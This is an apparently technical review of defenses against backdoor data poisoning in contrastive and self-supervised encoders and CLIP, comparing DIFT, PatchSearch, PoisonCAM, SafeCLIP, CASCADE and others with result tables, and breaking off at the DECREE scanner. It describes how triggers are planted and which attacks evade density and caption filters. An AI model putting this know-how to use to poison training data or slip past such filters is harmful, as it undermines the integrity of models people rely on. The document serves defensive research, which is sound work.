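Li and colleagues also combined filtering with pruning, which removes the parts of the network that could most amplify small changes in the input. Pruning the encoder retrained with N_min = 100 cut its ASR from 43.8% to 12.6%, with clean accuracy at 79.6%. Pruning without filtering gave an ASR of 14.3% and clean accuracy of 80.4%, so filtering contributed little to the combined result.

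### DIFT: filtering during training

Zhu and colleagues argue that clustering alone is too crude and that waiting until training ends makes a backdoor harder to remove. Their defense, DIFT (density-based identification and fine-tuning), looks for poisoned images while the encoder is still training.

After each pass through the data, DIFT computes every image's k-distance, the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor, and takes the images with the smallest values as candidates. An approximate nearest-neighbor search keeps this step fast. In CLIP, *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) flags images with large k-distances instead.

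Some clean images also lie in dense neighborhoods, so DIFT next compares the candidates with known clean images, called anchors. The defender supplies ten anchors from each class. For a candidate with features x, DIFT computes the average distance to the anchors of each class and keeps the smallest average:

$$\mathrm{MinDist}(x) = \min_{c}\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \|x - a_{c,j}\|$$

Here $a_{c,j}$ is the j-th anchor of class c. A clean candidate should be fairly close to the anchors of at least one class, while a poisoned one should be far from the anchors of every class. DIFT fits a mixture of two bell curves to these distances and keeps the candidates in the more distant group.

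It then intersects this set with the sets from earlier passes until the result stops changing. This removes images that looked suspicious in only one pass, which makes the set more precise but also loses many poisoned images, especially those near the edge of the group.

DIFT uses label spreading to recover poisoned images it has missed. It marks the surviving candidates as poisoned and the anchors as clean, then passes these labels from each image to nearby ones until every image has a label. Recall rose sharply on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although precision fell in some cases. Zhu and colleagues report that the encoder's attack success rate (ASR) stayed high when they left this step out.

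Finally, DIFT fine-tunes the encoder on the n images it has identified, using a loss that pushes their features apart:

$$L_{\mathrm{ft}} = -\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\sqrt{\|x_i - x_j\|^2 + \epsilon} \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\|x_i\|^2$$

The first term rewards a large average distance between the images. It includes a small constant ε for numerical stability, which is unrelated to DBSCAN's radius. The second term keeps the vectors from growing without limit. For two vectors of length a pointing in opposite directions, the loss is about −2a + λa². This is lowest at a = 1/λ, so λ controls how far the group spreads.

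This loss doesn't move frog images with the trigger back toward the other frog images. That has to happen afterwards, when DIFT restarts the learning-rate schedule and finishes training on the filtered data. BYOL and MoCo keep a second copy of the encoder, which would still contain the backdoor, so DIFT overwrites it with the fine-tuned weights. For MoCo, DIFT also empties the queue of stored features.

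Zhu and colleagues compared DIFT with two defenses from Li and colleagues: DBSCAN filtering with retraining, and the same filter followed by pruning. The table gives the ASR of CTRL at a 1% poisoning rate:

| Dataset | Method | No defense | DBSCAN | DBSCAN and pruning | DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 99.0% | 47.4% | 13.1% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo | 97.8% | 51.9% | 14.6% | 2.5% |
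| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 98.4% | 52.4% | 27.7% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 96.2% | 74.7% | 35.3% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | MoCo | 95.9% | 65.6% | 29.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 96.0% | 63.0% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 49.1% | 37.1% | 19.2% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet-100 | MoCo | 67.1% | 48.8% | 27.7% | 5.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 53.8% | 41.6% | 22.3% | 3.6% |

DIFT had the lowest ASR in every row. It lowered clean accuracy by at most 2 points on the CIFAR datasets and by 3.3 to 4.4 points on ImageNet-100, where the researchers had shrunk the images to 64 × 64 pixels.

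The comparison probably overstates DIFT's advantage over a well-tuned density filter. The 47.4% for DBSCAN on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR is close to the 43.8% that Li and colleagues got with N_min = 100, their weaker setting at this poisoning rate. With N_min = 30, they got 13.3%. Still, a defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate could easily pick the weaker setting. DIFT also uses labeled clean images that DBSCAN doesn't have, 100 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for each of the two datasets with 100 classes.

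The two teams' success rates may not be directly comparable either. If the triggered test images include real trucks, a harmless trigger scores about 10% on CIFAR-10, because a tenth of the images are trucks. If they exclude trucks, it scores far less. Pan and colleagues measured 1.8% on a SimCLR encoder trained without poison. DIFT's 2.0% fits this second way of counting. The results from Li and colleagues fit the first, so their 13.3% could be only about three points above a harmless trigger's score.

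When Zhu and colleagues tested DIFT without the fine-tuning step on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, the ASR was 86.4%, compared with 2.0% for the full method. Removing the poisoned images and continuing to train did little to remove the backdoor, because the encoder had already learned the trigger and further training on clean images rarely changed its response. The filter by Li and colleagues avoids this problem by discarding the encoder and training a new one from scratch.

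### Is the group really far from every class?

DIFT's anchor step works only if the poisoned candidates are farther from every class than the dense clean candidates are. But Li and colleagues, who used the same type of trigger and some of the same training methods, found poisoned images mixed with the target class. If the poisoned images were in the middle of the truck class, they would be close to the truck anchors, and DIFT would dismiss them as false alarms. However, Zhu and colleagues' plot of candidates from SimCLR on CIFAR-10 shows the poisoned and clean candidates well separated.

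Neither team reports both measurements for the same encoder, so we can only guess how the results fit together. The group might lie at one edge of the truck class. A very tight group is almost like hundreds of copies of one point, so it tends to supply either most of a truck's nearest neighbors or none. It could dominate the neighborhoods of a third of the trucks and be absent from the rest, which would give an average share near the 31% that Li and colleagues reported for MoCo on CIFAR-100. Its average distance from ten anchors spread across the class could still be large.

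The length of the feature vectors may also matter. The distances in the plot by Zhu and colleagues run up to about 10, but two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so they evidently didn't scale the features to length 1. A trigger that made a vector longer without changing its direction much would move an image far from every anchor. A linear classifier could still label that image a truck, and any measure that compares only directions could still place it near the trucks.

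Timing is another possible explanation, since DIFT measures the features during training and Li and colleagues measured them afterwards. Computing the entanglement ratio and MinDist for the same encoder at several points in training, with and without scaling, would do much to settle the question.

Zhu and colleagues tested CTRL, SSL-Backdoor and CorruptEncoder, but not BLTO. In plots by BLTO's developers, the triggered images overlapped the truck cluster. A density ranking might still find such images, but the anchor step might then discard them.

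### Clustering first, then searching for the trigger

*Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) uses clusters to find the trigger itself. Its method, PatchSearch, needs no labels or clean data, but assumes that the trigger is a small patch.

PatchSearch trains an encoder on the suspect data and divides the features into 1,000 clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest cluster center. It then looks for the part of an image that most affects its cluster assignment, using Grad-CAM, a tool that highlights the image regions behind a classifier's output. PatchSearch treats the cluster centers as the classes and takes the 60 × 60 pixel window with the strongest response as the candidate trigger.

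The next step tests whether this window acts like a trigger. PatchSearch pastes it onto 1,000 other images and counts how many move to the original image's cluster:

$$\mathrm{score}(x_i) = \sum_{x \in X^f} \mathbf{1}\left[\,C(x) \neq C(x_i)\ \text{and}\ C(x \oplus t_i) = C(x_i)\,\right]$$

Here $t_i$ is the window from image $x_i$, $X^f$ is the set of test images, and $C$ gives an image's cluster. The test images are the ones closest to their cluster centers, so they are hard to move to another cluster. A learned trigger should move many more of them than a window showing a dog's ear, which should move few.

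This test gives PatchSearch an advantage over a filter that uses only density. Near-identical photographs of one building can form a dense group, which such a filter could mistake for poisoned data. But pasting a patch from one of them onto pictures of dogs and boats probably won't move those pictures into the group.

Scoring every image would be slow, so PatchSearch scores two from each cluster, drops the quarter of clusters with the lowest scores, and repeats until no clusters remain. On ImageNet-100, it scored about 8,000 of 127,000 images. Of the 20 highest-scoring images, between 96.5% and 99.5% were poisoned on average.

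PatchSearch then pastes those 20 windows onto training images to create artificial poisoned examples, and trains a separate classifier to distinguish these from the originals. It removes every training image that the classifier flags. PatchSearch uses the clusters only to find the first few examples, and the classifier can catch poisoned images that k-means placed in other clusters.

With MoCo v3 and a 0.5% poisoning rate, PatchSearch removed 98.8% of roughly 650 poisoned images, along with about 900 clean ones, less than 1% of the data. After retraining, the attack success rate fell from 34.5% to 0.8%, close to the 0.5% for an encoder trained without the trigger. On a dataset with no poisoned images, PatchSearch removed about 6,000 images, or 5%, which lowered accuracy slightly.

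Like the other detectors, PatchSearch needs an encoder that has learned the trigger. With MoCo v2 and a smaller network, the attack success rate was only 14.2%, and PatchSearch couldn't find the poisoned images reliably. Tejankar and colleagues solved this by filtering the data with the more vulnerable MoCo v3 encoder, then training the smaller network on the filtered data. A defender can therefore choose an encoder for detection because it is easy to attack.

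CTRL's frequency pattern covers the whole image, so no single window contains all of it. PatchSearch is unlikely to work well against such a trigger, although the PatchSearch paper reports no test of this.

*Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (Qian, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduces PoisonCAM, which keeps most of this procedure but replaces Grad-CAM. PoisonCAM covers different parts of an image with 256 square masks, one at a time, and checks which cluster the masked image is assigned to. An area gets the highest score if hiding it moves the image to another cluster. Otherwise, the score depends on how far the image has moved from its cluster's center. PoisonCAM combines the scores into a map and takes the window with the highest total as the candidate trigger.

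Qian and colleagues report much better precision than PatchSearch, but the size of the improvement depends on whose PatchSearch results one uses. All the figures below are averages over ten target classes of ImageNet-100 with MoCo v3:

| Poisoning rate | Method and source | Poisoned images caught | Precision | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | PatchSearch, Tejankar and colleagues | 98.8% | 48.3% | 1,567 |
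| 0.5% | PatchSearch, rerun by Qian and colleagues | 84.4% | 5.4% | 12,808 |
| 0.5% | PoisonCAM | 98.7% | 49.3% | 1,571 |
| 1.0% | PatchSearch, Tejankar and colleagues | 99.0% | 59.5% | 2,368 |
| 1.0% | PatchSearch, rerun by Qian and colleagues | 99.0% | 20.9% | 10,741 |
| 1.0% | PoisonCAM | 99.1% | 64.3% | 2,215 |

Precision is the share of removed images that were actually poisoned. PoisonCAM's precision is more than 43 points higher than that of the PatchSearch rerun at both poisoning rates, but it exceeds the original PatchSearch results by 1 point at one rate and 5 points at the other. Qian and colleagues reran the official PatchSearch code with encoders they trained themselves, so PatchSearch may be less reliable than its developers' averages suggest. At the 0.5% rate, the average ASR was 4.8% after the PatchSearch rerun and 0.7% after PoisonCAM. The 4.8% was mostly due to two target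 classes, laptop (24.5%) and pirate ship (15.1%).

Qian and colleagues also tracked how the backdoor developed over 200 passes through the data. With "laptop" as the target, the encoder misclassified 2,390 triggered test images as laptops after 60 passes and 2,593 after 200. With "goose", the numbers were 566 and 1,758. A defense that acts during training, such as DIFT, could therefore find a clear group early for one target class but much later for another.

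### Filters that use clean or known poisoned examples

Pan and colleagues' own detector, ASSET, doesn't require the poisoned images to be close together. It trains a network with two opposing goals, using 1,000 clean images that need no labels. One goal lowers the variance among the network's outputs on the clean images, and the other raises the variance on suspicious training images. The two effects roughly cancel for clean training images, but poisoned images are affected mainly by the second, so their outputs vary more.

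ASSET first selects suspicious images to use for the second goal, because the clean majority of the full training set would outweigh the few poisoned images. It trains a small classifier on the backdoored encoder's features to distinguish training images from known clean ones. Clean training images resemble the known clean ones, so the images the classifier most confidently labels as training images are mostly poisoned.

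Against CTRL on SimCLR, ASSET caught 97.4% of the poisoned images and flagged 0.69% of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned, those rates would leave 13 poisoned images and discard about 340 clean ones, compared with 17 and about 5,050 for DBSCAN with N_min = 30. The ASR after retraining was 2.5%. ASSET also caught 91.5% and 96.0% of the images with the two patch triggers that had defeated the older detectors. These results suggest that having a set of clean images can help defenders more than looking for a dense group, although the ASSET and DBSCAN results come from different teams and encoders.

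Images that are certain to be clean are hard to obtain. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. In the same study, five defenses that rely on a clean set failed when less than 1% of that set was poisoned.

SAGE uses a small set of images that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned. It scores a new image by a weighted vote of this set, giving the most similar images the most weight. It compares images using features from a network trained on a separate dataset, so it doesn't depend on poisoned images forming a group during training on the poisoned data. Han and colleagues tested it only on attacks against supervised classifiers, but a defender of a contrastive encoder might try the same idea after confirming a few poisoned images by hand.

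*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) trains ordinary classifiers to recognize poisoned images from the features of ImageBind, a pretrained model. Defenders can therefore find poisoned images without first training an encoder on the suspect data, but the classifiers need examples of the attacks they are meant to catch.

There is little evidence on whether density filters work against the strongest recent attacks. Chen and colleagues didn't include a density filter in the main tests of their Noisy Alignment attack. The attack draws triggered images toward a common target, so they should form a dense group, but it isn't yet known whether DBSCAN or DIFT would find it. Among the defenses they did test, Beatrix caught 96% of the poisoned images on CIFAR-10 with 95% precision. DeDe, which tries to reconstruct images from their features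 and flags poor matches, did worse on larger images. Its score for separating poisoned from clean images, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.87 on CIFAR-10 to 0.58 on ImageNet-100.

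## Why do poisoned samples look sparse in CLIP and dense elsewhere?

DIFT flags images with unusually small k-distances in image-only encoders, while the CLIP detector in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* flags those with unusually large ones. Both rules can work on the same compact, isolated group because the k-distance depends on how many of the group's members are among the points searched.

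### The k-th neighbor can be inside or outside the group

Suppose a poisoned image is 0.1 from other poisoned images and 1.0 from the nearest clean one, and a typical clean image's 16th neighbor is 0.8 away. If the search covers at least 16 other poisoned images, the poisoned image's 16th neighbor is one of them and its k-distance is about 0.1. If the search covers fewer, the 16th neighbor is clean and the k-distance is at least 1.0. So even with the same encoder, the poisoned image looks much denser than a clean one in the first case and sparser in the second.

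CLIP datasets are very large, so the CLIP detector measures distances within random batches. In a batch of n images with poisoning rate γ, a poisoned image has (n − 1)γ poisoned companions on average. For n = 1,024 and γ = 0.01%, that is about 0.1, and the probability of having none is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1023} \approx 0.90$$

At a much lower poisoning rate, a poisoned image practically never shares a batch with 16 other poisoned images, so its 16th nearest neighbor is clean. At a rate of 1.6%, it shares a batch with about 16 others on average. Its 16th neighbor is then poisoned in slightly more than half of the batches, which sharply reduces its k-distance (the distance to that neighbor) in those batches.

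The same calculation applies to other searches. The dataset in the third row is Conceptual Captions, usually called CC3M. The paper's team could download only 2.3 million of its pairs, according to the code documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *detect-clip-backdoor-samples*.

| Images searched | Poisoning rate | Average number of poisoned companions | 16th neighbor in a compact, isolated group |
|---|---|---|---|
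| Batch of 1,024 | 0.01% | 0.1 | Clean |
| Batch of 1,024 | 1.6% | 16 | Clean or poisoned |
| All 2.3 million from CC3M | 0.01% | 230 | Poisoned |
| Batch of 1,024 from CIFAR-10 | 1% | 10 | Usually clean |
| All 50,000 from CIFAR-10 | 1% | 499 | Poisoned |

Whether poisoned images look sparse or dense depends on k/n, the neighbor's rank divided by the number of images searched. The 16th neighbor in a batch of 1,024 marks roughly the radius that contains 1.6% of the dataset. A poisoned group that makes up only 0.01% of the dataset has too few images to account for that share, so the radius extends past the group, however tight it is. The poisoned CLIP images would look dense if all of CC3M were searched, and searching CIFAR-10 in batches would make its poisoned images look sparse.

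A poisoned group only needs to be compact to look dense, but it must also be isolated to look sparse, since a compact group in the middle of a common class would have many clean neighbors close by. The large k-distances in CLIP are therefore evidence that poisoned images lie away from most of the data. They are weaker evidence that these images lie away from the target class. If one image in a thousand belongs to that class, a batch of 1,024 contains about one of them, so nearly all of the 16 neighbors must come from other classes wherever the poisoned group lies.

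### Comparing an image with its neighbors

A large k-distance can also mean that an image has an unusual subject. Density-ratio methods allow for this by comparing an image's k-distance with those of its neighbors. The simplified local outlier factor, SLOF, is the average ratio:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

Here $d_k(q)$ is the k-distance of image q, and $N_k(q)$ is the set of its k nearest neighbors. A score near 1 means the region around q is about as dense as the regions around its neighbors, and a higher score means the region around q is sparser.

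Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection*, point out that a ratio of distances isn't a ratio of densities. In m dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by $2^m$. Their method, DAO, therefore raises each ratio to a power:

$$\mathrm{DAO}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}(o)}$$

LID(o), the local intrinsic dimensionality at o, estimates how many independent directions the data vary in near o. It is usually far smaller than the number of coordinates in a feature vector. SLOF is the special case in which every LID equals 1.

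In the example above, a poisoned image with no poisoned neighbors has a k-distance of 1.0 and its clean neighbors have k-distances of 0.8, so each ratio is 1.25. Its SLOF score is 1.25, and its DAO score, with a LID of 10, is 9.3. If eight of the 16 neighbors are poisoned images with the same k-distance, their ratios are 1, and the SLOF score falls to 1.13 and the DAO score to 5.2. Both scores therefore fall gradually as poisoned neighbors are added, whereas the k-distance changes abruptly once there are 16.

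Neither score would help a defender find dense groups. A member of a large, tight group has neighbors from the same group, whose surroundings are just as dense, so its score is close to 1, like an ordinary image's. DIFT's approach works because it uses the k-distance directly.

Anderberg and colleagues tested DAO on synthetic data with two clusters, one of dimension 8 and the other of a dimension between 2 and 32. DAO, SLOF and plain k-distance did equally well when the dimensions matched. As the dimensions diverged, DAO stayed accurate while the other two became less accurate. K-distance lost the most accuracy because a single distance threshold tends to flag points in the higher-dimensional cluster. DAO also tended to do better on 393 real datasets, particularly where dimensionality varied widely. Web images probably vary in dimensionality too, since near-identical product photos differ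 in fewer respects than street scenes do.

### Detection at higher poisoning rates

If only the number of other poisoned images in the batch mattered, detection with k = 16 should fail once a poisoned image usually has more than 16 of them in its batch. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* used batches of 2,048, so this happens at a poisoning rate of about 0.8%. An appendix tests higher rates and measures detection by the AUC, the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, which is 50% by chance.

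| Poisoning rate | Average number of poisoned companions in a batch of 2,048 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | Near 100% with k = 16 |
| 5% | 102 | Near 100% with k = 16 |
| 10% | 205 | Falls with k = 16, recovers with k = 256 |

The last row fits the companion argument, because the 256th neighbor has to lie outside a group of 205. The first two rows don't fit, because at 5% almost every poisoned image has far more than 16 companions, yet the detector still ranked nearly all the poisoned images above clean ones.

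The detector compares each image with all the other images and captions in the batch, which share one feature space in CLIP. This makes the sparsity of poisoned samples more puzzling, because captions for the target class could give them even more close neighbors.

The poisoned group may be less tight than the example assumes. In the CLIP models that Carlini and Terzis trained, triggered images were about 0.66 apart on average. They could therefore be much closer together than random images and still have a sparser neighborhood than a photo of a common subject, which may have 16 very similar photos in the batch. The group would become denser as the attacker added images, but it might match the density of ordinary subjects only at a poisoning rate near 10%.

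That would explain the results for plain k-distance, but not for SLOF or DAO, which compare a poisoned image with its poisoned neighbors. To explain those scores, density would have to vary within the group. DAO's exponent could magnify even a small variation. With a LID of 20, for example, a ratio of 1.1 becomes 6.7. Publishing the k-distances of poisoned and clean images at each poisoning rate would help distinguish these explanations.

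A defender can also avoid the problem by measuring distances to a separate set of clean images. A poisoned image then has no other poisoned images among its neighbors, whatever the poisoning rate. The documentation in Ecosyste.ms recommends considering this when the poisoning rate may not be low, though it requires some data the defender knows is clean.

### How well the detector works against different triggers

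The main experiments covered several triggers and two image encoders, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer). Local density methods detected most attacks accurately, while detectors from supervised learning often failed. The local density methods were less accurate against the clean-label attack on ViT-B/16, with an AUC of only about 70%.

Clean-label poisoning adds the trigger to images that already show the target class and keeps a suitable caption. Because their content and captions match the class, these images may stay near it even after the encoder learns the trigger, so the poisoned group may be less isolated. That fits the weak result, but the AUC alone can't show where the images were in embedding space.

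A detector with an AUC of 70% leaves many poisoned images in the dataset. The paper tests filtering by removing the 10% of CC3M with the highest scores and retraining. If the scores of poisoned and clean images followed two bell curves of equal width, this cutoff would remove about 98% of the poisoned images at an AUC of 99%, but only about 30% at an AUC of 70%. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so these figures are only illustrative.

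The cutoff also discards a lot of clean data. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, 2.3 million pairs include about 230 poisoned ones, while the filter removes 230,000. Even with a perfect ranking, the filter would remove about 1,000 clean pairs for each poisoned one. A defender who accepts this loss doesn't need to know the poisoning rate, and web datasets contain many poor pairs worth removing anyway.

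### SafeCLIP checks whether image and caption agree

*Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) introduces SafeCLIP, a defense that detects poisoned pairs without measuring density. It uses the mismatch between image and caption, since most attacks pair a triggered image with a caption about something else. Ordinary CLIP training soon teaches the model to match the two. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the similarity scores of poisoned and clean pairs were indistinguishable after one pass through the data.

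SafeCLIP therefore begins with a warm-up:

1. For five passes, it trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone. A cat photo with a caption about planes joins the other cat photos, while its caption joins the other plane captions.
2. It applies the CLIP loss for one pass at about a hundredth of the normal learning rate. This links large groups of images to matching groups of captions without teaching the model many individual pairs.
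3. It computes the cosine similarity of each image to its own caption and fits a mixture of two bell curves. Pairs with more than a 90% probability of belonging to the higher curve form the "safe" set.

SafeCLIP then applies the CLIP loss only to the safe set and continues to train on the other images and captions separately. After each pass, it recomputes the similarities and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the full dataset.

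Without the gentle second step, 12.28% of poisoned pairs entered SafeCLIP's safe set, compared with 0.09% after one pass of that step. Two passes raised the share to 6.8%, presumably because the model had begun to learn the poisoned pairs. On a million pairs from CC3M, 500 of them poisoned, the initial safe set contained 11.4% of the data and, on average, less than one poisoned pair.

On the full CC3M dataset, SafeCLIP reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0% for a BadNets patch and from 100% to 0.3% for a trigger blended into the whole image. Average accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary CLIP training, and training took about 30% longer.

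SafeCLIP must score the pairs before the model learns the trigger, whereas the density detector needs a model that has already learned it. So a team about to train CLIP can use SafeCLIP directly, but with the density detector it would have to train one model to find the poisoned data and another on the remaining data.

Clean-label attacks are also difficult for SafeCLIP, because the caption fits the image. When Yang and colleagues tested correctly captioned images with a trigger on the million-pair subset, 94.5% fell outside the safe set. But if the safe set was about its usual size, 89% of all pairs also fell outside it, so a poisoned pair was about half as likely as an ordinary pair to enter it. This is much weaker separation than for mismatched captions. The ASR was still 0%, so training images and captions separately probably provided much of the protection.

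High poisoning rates cause another problem for SafeCLIP. Yang and colleagues expect images with the same trigger to cluster tightly even when the image encoder is trained alone, as in SimCLR. To discourage this, SafeCLIP matches one view of an image to the other view's nearest neighbor in a random pool of images, rather than to the other view itself. The pool seldom contains the trigger when poisoning is rare, but is more likely to at high rates. Without the pool, an attack on 16 specific images succeeded on two to four of them, depending on the dataset, instead of none.

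At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, Yang and colleagues couldn't separate most of the poisoned pairs after the warm-up. But they report an ASR of 0% for a patch trigger at that rate on MSCOCO, a set of about 80,000 captioned images, so poor separation doesn't always lead to a successful attack. At this rate, each poisoned image in a batch of 2,048 appears with about ten others, which is still fewer than the 16 neighbors the density detector uses.

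### What a shared caption adds to the grouping

The captions give CLIP a reason to group poisoned images that image-only encoders lack. For an image vector $x_i$ with caption vector $t_i$, the image half of the CLIP loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(x_i \cdot t_k/\tau)}$$

Unlike SimCLR's loss, CLIP's loss has no term that compares one image with another, so it never directly pushes two poisoned images apart. If the attacker gives every poisoned image the same caption, whose vector is t\*, CLIP pulls all of them toward t\*.

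When a batch contains two or more poisoned pairs, the loss still partly opposes the pull toward t\*, because t\* counts as both the right caption and a wrong one. If t\* appears m times and the model gives each copy a probability p of being the match, the gradient of the loss pulls the image toward t\* with weight 1 − mp. The m probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the extra copies weaken the pull but never reverse it. The other half of the loss, which matches captions to images, can push an image away from t\* if it fits the caption better than the other poisoned images do. Averaged over the poisoned images, this half doesn't reverse the pull either.

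This helps explain how poisoned images can group in CLIP at low temperatures, where SimCLR would strongly repel similar images from each other. But sharing a caption doesn't guarantee a tight group. If two images each have a similarity of s to the caption, their similarity to each other is at least 2s² − 1. At s = 0.5 this bound is −0.5, which rules out very little. Much of the grouping must still come from the encoder's shared response to the trigger.

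Attackers also tend to vary their captions. Yang and colleagues used real captions that mention the target class, and other attackers insert the class name into standard sentences. These captions are still similar to one another, and *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the captions of poisoned pairs cluster far more tightly in the text half of CLIP than those of clean pairs. Any competent text encoder should show this clustering, even one that hasn't learned the trigger, because it comes from what the captions mean.

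### An accidental backdoor in CC3M

The density detector also found a birthday cake picture that no attacker had planted. CC3M contains 798 nearly identical copies of it, about 0.03% of the dataset, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of a number icon".

The search for sparse neighborhoods found 798 near-duplicate cake pictures because it ran within batches of 2,048. A cake picture shares its batch with only about 0.7 others on average, so at k = 16 it looks isolated. In a search of the whole dataset, the same pictures would form an extremely dense group.

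Huang, Erfani and colleagues suspected that models had learned these pictures as a backdoor, so they searched for small patterns that would make a public CLIP model match any image to the cake caption. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* reports success rates of 92% and 99% for the triggers they recovered. According to their project page, *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*, they measured the 99% rate by applying the trigger to every image in the ImageNet validation set and adding the cake caption as an option alongside the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

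These results show that a small pattern can dominate the model's output, but they are weaker evidence that the repeated pictures created a backdoor, because researchers can often find patterns that mislead a clean model too. A control search targeted a shark class, but it started from random values and the cake search started from a cake picture, so the starting point could explain part of any difference between them.

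The explanation also requires CC12M to contain many similar cake pictures, because the 798 pictures are in CC3M, while the model in the 99% test was trained on CC12M, a larger set of captioned web images. A more direct test would be to train two models on CC3M, one with the cake pictures and one without, and run the same search on both.

The detector also flagged ordinary bad data. When a web link in CC3M has expired, the download sometimes returns a placeholder image, which is then paired with the original caption. Huang and colleagues found such pairs among the highest-scoring samples. Removing them probably does no harm, but a high score alone isn't evidence of an attack.

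### Newer detectors use the captions more directly

Because captions cluster, defenders can look for poisoned pairs without an encoder that has learned the trigger. CASCADE, a detector that Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in August 2026, first uses a captioning model to predict a text vector describing each image. It then compares how well the image matches this prediction with how well it matches its actual caption. A large difference suggests that the caption is wrong.

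The q pairs with the largest differences become a reference set of presumed poisoned pairs. CASCADE sets aside the pairs that look clearly clean and scores each remaining caption t by its average similarity to the captions in the reference set:

$$A(t) = 1 - \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\cos(t, t_j)$$

A low score means that a caption resembles the presumed poisoned ones. A pair is suspect if its caption belongs to the tight group, even if the image looks plausible. CASCADE turns each score into a p-value by counting how many reference captions score at least as high, and accepts the pair as clean if the p-value is below a chosen limit ε.

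In principle, this limits the chance of accepting a poisoned pair to ε. The guarantee assumes that the reference set is interchangeable with the poisoned pairs still to be found. But CASCADE builds that set from extreme mismatches, so the set may differ from the subtler poisoned pairs and may also include clean pairs with bad captions.

On CC3M with 0.5% of pairs poisoned, CASCADE had an average AUC of 98.7%. To catch every poisoned pair, it had to flag an average of 5.79% of the clean ones. In a dataset of 3 million pairs, it would flag about 170,000 clean pairs along with the 15,000 poisoned ones.

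Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, argue that density is the wrong property to rely on, because poisoned pairs can have the same density as clean ones and still teach the model the attacker's association. Their detector looks for relationships that an attack needs in order to work. One of its six measurements finds the k captions most similar to caption $y_i$, then averages the similarity between their images and image $x_i$:

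$$S_{y \to x}(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k^y(i)} x_i \cdot x_j$$

A beach photo captioned as a basketball would score low, because captions similar to "basketball" mostly accompany pictures of basketballs. Other measurements count how often a phrase recurs in the dataset and test whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit better with the captions of similar images. TraceGuard ranks the pairs by several combinations of these measurements and looks for those near the top of more than one ranking.

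Across 19 attack setups on CLIP and text-generating models, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of poisoned examples and 5.4% of clean ones. In 13 of the setups, the attack's remaining effect after retraining was at most 1%. TraceGuard also removed data when there was no poison, and it failed against some attackers who knew how it worked.

The criticism of density applies less clearly to the CC3M detector. An encoder trained on the poisoned data is more likely to group images by their trigger than the fixed, pretrained encoders TraceGuard uses, which never learned the trigger. The same images can therefore have different densities under the two kinds of encoder, and a fair comparison would measure both.

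The CC3M detector was not built to find some kinds of attack. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) poisons the captions instead of the images, so the poisoned samples may not share a visual pattern that would group them together. *BadCLIP++* (2026) reports that three data filters caught some newer attacks inconsistently and that its own poisoned samples evaded the filters best.

A defender can also break the link between image and caption without deciding which pairs to delete. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) assigns new captions to images during training by comparing their fine-grained features. If poisoned images receive captions that fit what they show, CLIP no longer pulls them toward a common target. The method reduced attack success and gave better accuracy than earlier defenses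 that also replaced captions.

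## What can the grouping reveal when only the trained encoder is available?

People who download an encoder usually can't see the images or captions it was trained on, so they can't filter the training data. But they can run their own images through the encoder and examine the features. If a trigger gives unrelated images similar features, a defender can search for a pattern that has this effect. A dataset owner who planted the trigger can test for it directly.

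### Searching for a pattern that makes images look alike

A defender could train a classifier on the encoder and scan the classifier. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) shows why this often fails. They backdoored a CIFAR-10 encoder so that triggered images had features like those of a photographed digit "1". Neural Cleanse, an older scanner, flags classifiers with an anomaly index above 2. The index was 2.18 for a digit classifier built on this encoder, but 1.23 for an object classifier and 1.49 for a traffic-sign classifier, which have no class for the digit. The defender would have to guess the attacker's task to find the backdoor this way.

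Their own scanner, DECREE, examines the encoder itself. They based it on the average cosine similarity among 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images:

| Encoder | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

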